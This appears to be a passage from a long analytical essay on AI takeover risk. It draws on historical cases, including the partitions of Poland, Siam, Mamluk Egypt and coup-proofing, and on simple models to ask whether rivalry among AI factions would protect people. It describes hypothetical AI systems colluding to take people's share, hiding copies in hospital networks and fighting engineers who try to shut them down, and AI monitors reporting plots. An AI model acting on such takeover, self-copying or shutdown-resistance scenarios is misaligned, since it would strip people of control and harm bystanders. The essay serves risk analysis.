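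By the 1750s, Britain's mainland colonies had more than a million settlers, while New France had perhaps 70,000. The French wanted furs, and they needed Native warriors to make up the difference in numbers. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how neither the French nor the Native nations of the Great Lakes could command the other, so each had to learn what would persuade the other. French governors handed out gunpowder and cloth every year and helped settle disputes between villages.

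This leverage shrank after the French surrendered Canada in 1760. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, cut back the gifts because he no longer had to outbid anyone. Native forces responded in 1763 by capturing eight British forts. Britain then resumed the gifts and forbade colonists to settle west of the Appalachians, though it couldn't stop all of them. The Native nations no longer had a second empire to turn to, but they won back part of what they had lost because they could still do Britain a great deal of damage.

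The American Revolution again left Native nations between two rival powers. According to *Building an American Empire*, American statesmen feared Native armies that they thought far outnumbered their own, and alliances with European empires made those armies more dangerous. In 1791, a confederacy of Native nations killed more than 600 American soldiers in a single battle.

But Britain repeatedly left its allies out of its settlements with the United States. In the peace treaty of 1783, it gave up the land south of the Great Lakes without mentioning the nations that lived there. In 1794, the commander of a British fort kept its gates shut to warriors retreating from a defeat by American troops, because he didn't want to start a war. During the peace talks of 1814, British negotiators asked for a Native buffer state between Canada and the United States, then dropped the demand when the Americans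 refused. After that, no European power would arm the Great Lakes nations against the United States, and in 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act.

Kokotajlo's comment fits these later events well. The dispossession of Native nations required only that one rival value peace with the other more than it valued its Native allies. The two rivals didn't have to plan it together. An AI faction that had armed people against a rival could make the same choice once the rival offered good terms.

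Adelman and Aron connect the loss of leverage with the shift from competing empires to nation-states with fixed borders. In *On Borderlands*, Hämäläinen and Truett (2011) call Adelman and Aron's essay a landmark but think later research has moved beyond it. They object to histories that explain everything by what empires and nations did, and they report that historians now see early America as less colonial and more Native than before.

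The Comanches remained powerful after Spain and France had gone. They raided hundreds of miles into Mexico in the 1830s and 1840s, and the last of them surrendered to the United States Army only in 1875. Their power came largely from horses, bison and trade. To the extent that Native nations succeeded through their own strength, imperial rivalry deserves less of the credit, and people hoping to live safely between AI factions should pay more attention to what they could do alone.

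### How three rivals divided Poland

In 1772, the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe, but its army had fewer than 25,000 soldiers and a single member of its parliament could block any law. Its neighbours, Russia, Prussia and Austria, each had well over 100,000 soldiers. They distrusted one another, and Russia and Austria were close to war. Russia was defeating the Ottoman Empire, and Austria threatened to fight if Russia kept its conquests along the Danube.

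Frederick the Great of Prussia pushed for Russia to take land from Poland instead, and for Prussia and Austria to take some as well, so that none of the three fell behind. Poland lost about 30% of its territory and a third of its people.

The deal resembles the one in which two AI systems avoid a war by taking people's share. It was also easy to keep, because all three powers occupied their new land at about the same time, so none had to trust another to hand over its share later, and none became strong enough to overpower the other two.

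Poland then tried to exploit the rivalry. In 1790, it made a defensive alliance with Prussia, which hoped to get the cities of Danzig and Thorn in return. Poland refused to hand them over. It adopted a new constitution in 1791 that would have given it a much stronger government, and Russia invaded the following year. Prussia ignored the alliance and joined Russia in a second partition, which gave it both cities. In 1795, the three powers took everything that was left.

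Poland had some value to Prussia as an ally, but Prussia could gain more by taking its territory. When Poland tried to strengthen itself through reforms, its neighbours chose to attack before the reforms took effect. People trying to rebuild their power among rival AI factions could face the same problem, because the factions might tolerate them while they were weak but agree to act against them once they started to recover.

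Poland's later history is more encouraging. It bears on the second prediction, that a war among those who have taken power would return some of it to those who lost it. When Russia went to war with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1914, both sides wanted Polish soldiers, so both promised Poles some form of self-government. Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom in 1916 but kept control of it. Poland became independent in 1918.

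So a war among conquerors can free the people they conquered. But Poles waited 123 years and regained their state only because all three empires collapsed in the same war. If Germany or Russia had won outright, the winner would probably have kept Poland or ruled it through a dependent government. Poles also remained a large population that could supply armies and run a country, which people might not be after a century under AI systems.

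### Why Siam survived

Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence while Britain and France took over the countries around it. By the 1890s, Britain held Burma to the west and France held Vietnam and Cambodia to the east.

Britain mostly wanted trade, and it already had most of Siam's foreign trade under an 1855 treaty that kept import duties low, so ruling the country would have cost money and brought in little. France wanted land along the Mekong River. In 1893, French gunboats forced their way to Bangkok. King Chulalongkorn had hoped Britain would help, but it advised him to accept the French terms, and he gave up his claims to most of what is now Laos.

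The rest of the country survived because both empires preferred to keep their armies apart. In 1896, they agreed not to send troops into the Chao Phraya valley, where most of Siam's people and wealth were. Siam was not a party to the agreement. It later ceded provinces to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

The Siamese government also helped protect its own independence. It hired foreign advisers, brought distant provinces under officials from Bangkok, and reformed its courts and taxes. These changes gave the empires fewer excuses to step in and allowed Britain to rely on Siam to keep order and protect British trade.

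Poland's neighbours wanted its farmland, taxpayers and recruits more than they wanted a buffer between their armies. Britain and France could find plenty of land elsewhere and had more to fear from a shared border, so they left Siam independent between them. Two AI factions might likewise spare an area where people live if each would rather border people than its rival's factories. This would last only while neither faction could secretly use the area against the other. People might also lose everything outside it, as Siam lost its outer provinces.

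### How often states between rivals survive

We can't tell from one survivor and one victim which outcome is more common. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal tracked just over 200 states between 1816 and 2000. By her definition, a state dies when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. She counted 66 deaths, 50 of them violent.

Fazal treated a state as a buffer if it lay between two lasting rivals. She used statistical models of survival to compare buffer states with others, allowing for differences such as military power and alliances. Buffer states were considerably more likely to die violently. If rivalry between neighbours usually protected the state between them, she should have found the opposite.

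She attributes this to a commitment problem. Both rivals might be content to leave the buffer alone, but each fears that the other will take it first.

A rival may invade a buffer state even if it thinks the other side probably won't. Suppose, using invented figures, that an independent buffer is worth 5 units of security to each rival, and that taking it is worth nothing on balance because the losses from conquest cancel the gain. If the other side takes it, a rival loses 20 units. A rival that sees a 10% chance of this expects to gain 2.5 units by holding back, so it leaves the buffer alone. A rival that sees a 30% chance expects to lose 2.5 units by holding back, so it invades. Invading becomes the better choice once the chance exceeds 20%, even though neither rival wants the buffer for its own sake and both would be better off if it stayed independent.

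The Anglo-French agreement of 1896 made each side less afraid that the other would move first. AI factions could need a similar agreement for any port or chip factory that people still owned. Otherwise one faction might seize it only to keep it from the other, leaving people worse off than if they faced only one faction.

Fazal also found that violent state death became rare after 1945. She attributes this mostly to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Nuclear weapons and the falling value of captured land could also explain part of the change. If she is right, small states became safer when the strongest state supported a rule that protected them, and the rivalry between their neighbours mattered less.

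Her figures record whether a government survived, but an annexed population might keep its farms and houses. In Bales's terms, annexation always means some disenfranchisement but not always incapacitation. Her list also leaves out most Native American nations, because it covers only states that had formal relations with the major powers. Adding them would probably show weak parties faring worse.

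### Local rivalries in the Spanish conquest of Mexico

Hernán Cortés's force of about 500 soldiers was the weakest party in Mexico when it landed in 1519. The Aztec rulers of Tenochtitlan collected tribute from several hundred towns, many of which resented them. The state of Tlaxcala had stayed independent, but it was surrounded by Aztec territory and often at war with the Aztecs.

The Tlaxcalans first fought the Spanish and then joined them, because they saw a chance to defeat their old enemy, the Aztecs. In the final siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought alongside tens of thousands of local allies. Smallpox had killed much of the city's population the year before, including its new emperor.

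The role of disease in the conquest matters for the comparison with AI. Critics of the AI Impacts essay on the conquistadors argued that epidemics had devastated the American empires, so the Spanish victories are weak evidence of how a small force would do against a healthy society. Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay, replied that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without the help of epidemics. He also thinks disease helped Cortés mostly by causing disorder, which other things could cause too.

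The Spanish had rivalries of their own. In 1520, the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest Cortés. The Aztec emperor Moctezuma, whom Cortés was holding prisoner, exchanged messages with Narváez. But before the messages led to anything, Cortés defeated Narváez in a night attack. He then persuaded most of the beaten soldiers to join him, so the Aztecs faced a single, larger army.

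The Spanish crown rewarded Tlaxcala by excusing it from some taxes and letting its nobles run local affairs, and Tlaxcala kept some of these privileges for nearly three centuries. But it became part of a Spanish colony, and epidemics killed most of its people. Tlaxcala had leverage because Spain needed help against the Aztecs. Once the Aztecs were defeated, Spain needed Tlaxcala much less, and settlers kept arriving.

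The Tlaxcalans had reason to think they could manage 500 foreigners, but they couldn't have known how many more would follow. People deciding whether to back one AI faction against another would be in a similar position, and would have less excuse for a mistake, because they already know that AI systems can copy themselves and improve.

The Mexican case also shows that the most important rivalry might be among people. Kokotajlo imagines that China, the United States and others each have a misaligned AI system, which tells the people around it that the foreign systems are worse. Most of these people don't trust their own system, but they obey it because they fear the others more. The systems then fight their wars through the countries. In Mexico, the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl the Younger had opposed the alliance with the Spanish, and Cortés hanged him during the campaign of 1521.

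### Soldiers who took over Egypt

Medieval Egypt is a better guide than the conquests discussed so far to what happens after servants overthrow their masters and then quarrel. Ayyubid sultans bought boys, most of them Turks from the steppes north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry. These enslaved soldiers, called mamluks, were useful because they had no local families or estates to divide their loyalty.

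In 1250, a group of mamluks killed a new sultan who had been promoting his own men over them. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. More than forty sultans reigned in those 267 years, and other mamluks deposed or killed many of them. This repeated fighting among the new rulers did not return the old ones to power.

The Ayyubids did try to take advantage of the mamluks' infighting. In 1254, the mamluk sultan Aybak had a rival commander murdered, and hundreds of the dead man's followers fled to Syria, where Ayyubid princes still ruled. The prince of Kerak twice attacked Egypt with their help and lost both times. One of the exiles, Baybars, went back to Cairo in 1260 to fight the Mongols beside the mamluks he had fled. He then murdered the sultan and took the throne. Three years later, he captured the prince of Kerak, who had once sheltered him, and ordered his death.

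So a losing faction was willing to ally with the displaced rulers, as optimists about AI conflict would predict. But the exiles wanted power for themselves, and they supplied most of the fighting skill. Even if they had captured Cairo, the prince would have depended on soldiers who had already helped overthrow his family.

A deadlock in 1412 came closer to giving power to someone outside the factions. Baybars had established a line of caliphs in Cairo, religious leaders with no army, because a government of former slaves needed their blessing. When two commanders defeated the reigning sultan, neither would accept the other as sultan, so they gave the throne to the caliph. About six months later, one of the commanders, now strong enough to do without the compromise, made himself sultan.

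Two evenly matched AI factions might make people the same kind of offer. Both could accept a human government because neither feared it. Its authority would then last as long as the deadlock, unless it used the time to gain power that didn't depend on either faction.

Ordinary Egyptians had no more say under one mamluk faction than another. Factions sometimes recruited crowds in Cairo for street fighting, but didn't give them a share in government. The officers lived on taxes from villages, which gave them a reason to keep the peasants at work. This is like Thompson's case of an AI system that taxes people because it wants them to keep producing.

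The mamluks also agreed on who could compete for power. Some sultans passed the throne to their sons, but the highest military posts mostly went to men who had come to Egypt as slaves and gone through the same training. Each faction wanted to control this system, and none had much reason to abolish it. AI factions could likewise fight for generations while agreeing that only AI systems may govern.

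### Rulers who set armed forces against each other

The first prediction, that rivalry would prevent a joint takeover, has better support from research on military coups. Many rulers fear their own armies and create other armed forces to watch them. People who hope to use some AI systems to guard against others would be in much the same position, which is why this research came up in an online discussion of Kokotajlo's conquistador comparison.

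James Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, described how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. They gave key posts to relatives and members of trusted communities, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that spied on the army and on each other. The second army could be smaller than the regular one, but it had to be loyal and close enough to the capital to fight off a surprise attack.

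These guards can become dangerous themselves. In 1984, when Syria's president Hafez al-Assad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat sent the guard force he commanded into the streets of Damascus. Other units blocked it, and Rifaat soon went into exile. Having more than two armed forces saved the president, because the others could stop the one he had built to protect himself.

Quinlivan studied three countries whose rulers had lasted, so he couldn't show how often the method fails. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) covers 110 countries over fifty years. She recorded which security forces each country had and whether they were independent of the army, then compared what happened when soldiers attempted coups. Attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had set other forces against the army.

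Security forces outside the army have a reason to resist a coup, because officers who seize power may disband them or put them under army command. In 1982, members of Kenya's air force took over the national radio station, but the army and a paramilitary police unit defeated them within a day.

But De Bruin also found that creating a new force can provoke a coup, since officers resent losing money and status to it. In Ghana, Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard with better equipment than the army's. Army officers overthrew him in 1966, and the guard held out for only a few hours.

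Rival security forces can still make a ruler safer, even if they provoke more coup attempts. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. At that rate, a ruler who faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year has a 2% chance of losing power. If a new guard raises the chance of an attempt to 6% but only a quarter of attempts succeed, his chance of losing power falls to 1.5%, though his country will see more fighting. Some coups also turn into civil wars when neither side can win quickly, and De Bruin finds that rival security forces make this more likely.

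In Sudan, rival armed forces cooperated against civilians before fighting each other. President Omar al-Bashir built a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, out of militias, partly to protect himself from the army. In April 2019, after months of protests, the army and the Rapid Support Forces removed him together. They agreed to share power with civilians, then forced the civilians out in October 2021. In April 2023, they went to war with each other. The war drove more than ten million people from their homes, and neither side's losses returned civilians to power.

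Both predictions failed in Sudan. The two forces were rivals, but each expected to keep its weapons and businesses after Bashir fell, so neither had much reason to defend him. Their later war with each other did not return power to the people they had pushed aside.

Sudan is only one case, and De Bruin's results suggest that guards usually make coups harder. Whether guards resist a coup depends on what they expect to lose. An AI system that monitors others would have a strong reason to report a plot if it expected the plotters to shut it down after they won, and a much weaker one if it trusted them to share power. People could therefore make monitoring more reliable by choosing AI systems that would have trouble trusting each other, and by rewarding those that report plots.

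### How far these cases apply to AI

People usually know how a historical case ended before they choose it as a comparison. Someone who expects AI systems to combine against people will think of Poland, and someone who doesn't can answer with Siam. The Great Lakes can support either side, depending on whether one picks 1750 or 1830. Fazal and De Bruin partly avoid this problem by choosing cases by their starting position. Fazal included states between rivals whether or not they survived, and De Bruin included rulers who had guards whether or not a coup overthrew them.

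Their results can be reconciled because they concern different situations. A buffer state sits between rivals it doesn't control and has a high risk of losing its independence. A ruler who pays and commands several armies is usually safer from coups than one who relies on a single army. People are closer to the ruler now, because they own the computers and decide which AI systems to run. They would be closer to the buffer state if the systems got control of their own hardware, so the evidence from coups shouldn't reassure anyone about that situation.

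Almost all the weak parties in these cases could also do something their rivals wanted. Native nations supplied furs and warriors, Siam kept order for British merchants, and Egyptian peasants grew the mamluks' food. They could learn from their stronger rivals too. Native fighters became expert with European guns, and Siam hired Europeans to train its officials. People may be unable to catch up with AI systems by learning from them, so these cases could make people's prospects look better than they are.

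Kokotajlo invented a story to illustrate this difference. In it, European traders reach an island called Atlantis in 1500. Cliffs protect the island from invasion, so the Europeans can settle only if the islanders let them. The islanders buy European goods and hire European workers, but their religion forbids them to understand European ideas. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly all of the economy. Kokotajlo finds it very hard to believe that the islanders would still be in charge.

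The story matches people's position better than the conquest of Mexico, because the islanders start out in control and invite the newcomers in as servants. But its ending is fictional, so it isn't evidence. A critic in the same discussion accepted that AI systems could become very powerful, and doubted only that they would form a coalition against people. The critic answered Kokotajlo's comparison of people to horses by pointing out that horses didn't build humans or each start out with a human servant. AI systems that began by serving different owners could keep some of those ties.

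European governments agreed to partition Poland even though they waited weeks for letters and could only guess at one another's intentions. AI systems might reach such deals faster and on a larger scale if they could read one another's programs.

Some deals could be harder for AI systems, though. Russia, Prussia and Austria could see what land each had taken, whereas AI factions could hide their gains from each other much more easily. The three monarchs had also dealt with each other for decades and knew the customs of European diplomacy. AI systems from different developers might have no shared customs to rely on.

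Another difference is that people might have less time to adapt. Native nations around the Great Lakes had generations to learn how to deal with the French and British, and after Amherst cut back British gifts, they could show him the consequences by going to war. If the balance among AI factions changed every few months, people might still be negotiating with one faction when another overtook it. They would also have little chance to build the reputation for fighting back that made Britain restore its gifts.

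## What open conflict among AI systems would do to people

Rival AI factions may fail to reach a settlement because each expects to win or because neither can trust the other's promises. If they fight, the war could destroy things people need to live. Fear of a rival's lead could make a government or an AI system attack sooner. Even without fighting, competition could push each side to hand more and more decisions to AI.

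### Harm to bystanders

AI systems depend on electricity, chips and data cables, so warring factions would probably try to cut off each other's supplies. People depend on much of the same infrastructure. In 1991, American-led air attacks knocked out most of Iraq's power supply to weaken its armed forces. Water pumps and sewage works stopped too, and disease spread among civilians for months after the ceasefire.

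AI factions would have less reason than human armies to limit this kind of damage. An army that ruins a country's farmland may go hungry, but an AI faction needs no food, so it could flood a valley to wreck a rival's data centre without being harmed by the loss of the farms. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry more about side effects like this than about AI systems that hate people. They quote Stephen Hawking's remark that someone building a hydroelectric project may flood an anthill without hating ants.

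A faction at war might also take land and energy it would have left alone in peacetime, because it needed more factories than its rival. If it had to retreat, it might destroy whatever it couldn't carry, including the power stations people used. Some of the damage would outlast the war. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's observation that a person who poisons a forest decides what burdens later generations will bear. People could suffer what Bales calls incapacitation even though neither faction wanted power over them.

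A faction that cared about people could reduce the harm, but its rival could exploit that concern by putting data centres under hospitals. The caring faction would then have to choose between attacking the data centres, which would kill patients, and letting its rival grow.

### Attacking before a rival gets too far ahead

A war over AI could start before any AI system has taken power, since a government might attack rather than be left behind. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that belief in a coming takeover could be enough to start a war, even if nobody could ever build an AI system capable of taking over.

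The government would have to be fairly sure that waiting would leave it under its rival's control, though. Suppose it values staying independent at 100, fighting now at 30 and falling under its rival's control at 0. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of falling under that control if it waits is more than 70%. If the war would be nuclear, and it values that outcome at 5, the threshold rises to 95%.

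Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and bombing data centres would be extremely dangerous because the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

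Fearon thinks even a superintelligent AI system would struggle to disarm a nuclear power, because the country could take countermeasures. If governments believed him, they would have less reason to strike first. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear of being disarmed can make a government quick to fire in a crisis.

Governments could easily misjudge the danger, because they can't count AI systems as they count missiles. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its computers, so both sides could expect to win. Faster weapons would leave them less time to discover the mistake, and a country losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision.

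People and AI systems could also each have reasons to attack the other first, as in Saklakov's model. Rivalry among AI systems could make this worse, because preparations against another AI system may look like preparations against people. Suppose an AI system hides copies of itself in hospital networks so that a rival can't delete it. The engineers who find the copies think it is escaping human control, so they start shutting it down, and it fights back.

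More rivals also means more pairs that could go to war. Two rivals form one pair, and five form ten. If each pair had a 1% chance of going to war each year, two rivals would have about a 10% chance of at least one war in a decade, while five would have about a 63% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a bid for sole rule is less attractive when there are more rivals, which suggests that the chance for each pair would be lower. But with five rivals, it would have to fall to about 0.1% a year for the overall risk to be as low as with two.

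### Falling behind by keeping people in charge

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control without any attack and without any AI system setting out to gain power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People influence them partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
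3. As AI replaces this work, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harm to people, and AI systems may respond to those incentives more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that have replaced their workers can spend the profits on lobbying.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

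The second step is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a government that didn't need people. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%, so firms need people as workers and customers. Governments need them to pay taxes and serve in the army and police, and even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order.

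Kulveit and colleagues use states funded by oil to show what happens when a government needs its citizens less. Such a government can do without most people's taxes and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal, so it has less reason to listen to anyone else. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI systems as police would need its citizens even less.

Competition drives the third step. A shipping company that waits for a manager to approve each new route loses business to one whose AI system decides in a second. Governments face similar pressure from foreign rivals. Suppose two AI factions start equally strong, and one grows by 30% a year while the other consults people on important decisions and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the faction that consults people has 17% of their combined strength. If it stops consulting people so that it can keep up, people lose their influence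 over both factions.

The change could begin well before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If a team lets its assistants make most of the judgements, its work may no longer reflect what people value, but the team could still outperform people working without AI.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control in an army could shrink in steps too small to notice until people have already given up their authority. For example, an officer might choose targets one year, approve a list of targets the next, and later have only ten seconds to object to an attack that has already begun.

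Kulveit and colleagues think people could become richer in this process and still lose most of their influence. Suppose people's yearly income doubles from 100 to 200 while AI systems' income grows from nothing to 9,800. People then have 2% of all income, so the economy produces mostly for AI systems. If AI systems also bid up land rents tenfold, people can rent only a fifth as much land as before, even with their doubled income. The loss of influence over the economy is part of what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Losing the land they need to grow food could also incapacitate people.

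### Whether people would stop it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds it implausible that people would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People respond to a technology according to what they think it means for them, so they might organise against AI before it had done most of the damage. He cites Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

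People would probably resist disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how much. But rivalry limits what resistance in one place can achieve. If American voters forced their government to keep people in charge and China's government didn't do the same, the United States might fall behind, and frightened voters might then change their minds. Jedlička also doesn't expect the resistance to be peaceful. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

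*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that a catastrophe of this kind is about ten times less likely than one caused by misaligned AI or by a small group of people seizing extreme power, though this figure is only a guess. It adds that handing decisions to aligned AI systems could be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. Chin and colleagues offer some support for this, because in their account people can keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient whose AI doctor reliably does what she wants may have more control over her health than one with a careless human doctor. But competition could make the AI doctor less reliable if hospitals that put patients' wishes first lost money to those that didn't.

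The critic also suggests that people could deal with problems as they appear, but the early signs may not be bad. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. Voters might see no reason to act while their pay was going up.

People could also protect their income by owning shares in AI companies, or by having the state tax those companies and pay the money out to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such payments would make people dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. Shares would give people an independent income, but only if shareholders still had some control over the companies and the new wealth didn't go to businesses they couldn't invest in.

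Ending the rivalry might not solve the problem either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system without competitors could leave people in the same position, even if its goal was their welfare. People's power to overrule the system would sometimes get in the way of that goal. If the system counted only their welfare and gave little weight to this power, its best plan could be to make the power useless.

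### One dominant AI system or many

If one AI system will rule everything, people get one chance to give it good goals. With many AI systems of similar strength, a mistake in one needn't be fatal, and developers can correct it in the next. The others might also restrain a hostile system, much as most societies survive having some criminals. This works only if attack isn't much easier than defence and enough of the other systems are on people's side.

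Competition may undo this advantage over time. In Mohseni's model, AI systems that leave people a share of resources lose ground to those that don't, unless something holds the others back. AI systems could also change one another's opinions, and even random changes would usually take them further from what people want. The defences that stop a hostile AI system from disabling its rivals would also stop a friendly one from disabling hostile rivals.

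In multiplayer strategy games, players usually team up against whoever is ahead. After many rounds, they often settle into two evenly matched blocs that fight for the rest of the game. AI factions that behaved this way could prevent any one faction from ruling alone, but people would have to live through one war after another. If each war had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the chance over ten wars would be about 40%. A world with many AI systems could therefore start out safer than a world with one and become more dangerous the longer the fighting continued.

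### How much the factions would have to lose

Suppose AI systems have already taken over and start fighting each other. Under the definition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A war among their rulers might not give them a way. In Mamluk Egypt, such fighting only replaced one group of mamluks with another.

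People could take power back by force only if the war left every AI faction weaker than people. Enough people would also have to survive with the skills and equipment to run a society, and they would have to act before any faction could rebuild.

Suppose people have 2 units of strength and two AI factions have 49 each. If the factions go to war and people lose nothing, each faction must lose 47 of its 49 units, or about 96%, just to fall to people's level. If people lose half their strength in the war, each faction must lose about 98%. Each must also lose about 98% if people lose nothing but the weakened factions could join forces against them. If people lose half their strength and the factions could join forces, each must lose about 99%.

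Wars rarely weaken both sides this much. The engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple model of combat during the First World War, in which each side destroys its enemy's strength at a rate proportional to its own. If a side with strength *a* fights a weaker side with strength *b* until the weaker has nothing left, the winner still has

√(*a*² − *b*²)

Two factions with exactly 49 units each would wipe each other out, which is the best case for people. If the factions have 50 and 48, the winner loses 72% of its strength but finishes with 14 units, which still makes it seven times as strong as people. For the winner to end up weaker than people, with less than 2 units, the factions' starting strengths would have to differ by less than about 0.04 units.

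The model also assumes that the AI factions fight to the end. Factions that could see people catching up would have a strong reason to agree to a ceasefire first.

People might not keep their 2 units for long under AI rule. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in human skills once they think AI will take over the work. A few decades after a takeover, perhaps nobody would know how to run a power grid. The factions might also be running the farms and hospitals, so the damage that made the factions weak enough to overthrow could leave people without food or medicine.

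Even if people came out of the war stronger than the only surviving AI faction, they might have very little time before it overtook them. Suppose people still have 2 units of strength and the faction has 1. If the faction doubles its strength every six months by repairing data centres and copying itself, while people's strength grows by 5% a year, it overtakes them after a little over six months. If the war had reduced the faction to 0.1 units, a twentieth of people's strength, they would have about 27 months. People would have to find and destroy every copy before then, because a single copy on a hidden computer could start growing again.

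People might regain control of one region without defeating the AI factions everywhere. If both factions left an island to fight elsewhere, the islanders could govern themselves until either faction returned. The islanders would be safer if the island had nothing that either faction wanted.

### What would improve people's chances

People's chances would be much better if the factions still depended on industry that people ran. Suppose human workers operate the mines, power stations and chip factories that provide 90% of each faction's strength. If the workers stopped, each faction would fall from 49 units to 4.9. A war would then have to destroy only about 59% of the remainder to bring each faction down to people's 2 units. But the workers would need to stop supplying both factions, or the one they still supplied would win.

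This is how oppressed people have often regained power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst governments needed human workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI factions had replaced those workers and soldiers, a war between them wouldn't have to end with people regaining power.

One faction might also restore people's rights in return for their help. If each faction has 49 units of strength and people have 2, people can decide who wins. In Lanchester's model, an alliance with 51 units defeats a faction with 49 and finishes with about 14. If the allies suffer losses in proportion to their strength, the AI faction keeps about 13.6 units and people keep about 0.6. The faction is then as dominant over people as it was before the war, and there is no longer a rival faction that people could help instead.

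People would therefore need to get part of their reward before they fought. A promise of elections after the war would be worth little, but control of the power supply to the faction's data centres could still protect people once the war ended. The faction might refuse to hand over anything so important unless it was about to lose and had no other possible ally. People would have the best chance of keeping their rights if the winner wanted them to govern themselves, because it would then have no reason to break its word.

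### If AI systems no longer need to control people

People might regain some freedom without defeating any AI system. Bales suggests in a footnote that disempowerment could be temporary, because an AI system might leave people alone once its abilities exceeded the Goldilocks zone, the range in which it gains by controlling them.

This would end active domination, since the AI system would stop giving people orders. People would still be dominated in the weaker sense, because it could start again at any time. They might also remain incapacitated if it kept the land and energy they needed, or if it changed the world so much that they couldn't live well. Bales notes that an AI system that gets nothing of value from people has one less reason to avoid harming them. And if AI systems still made the decisions that shaped civilisation, people would remain disenfranchised even if they lived comfortably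 and ran their own towns.

Rivalry could delay even this limited recovery. A single AI system with 98 units of strength might see no point in controlling people who have 2. But if two factions have 49 each, both have to worry that people will help the other. Each might therefore keep watching and controlling people long after it stops needing their labour.
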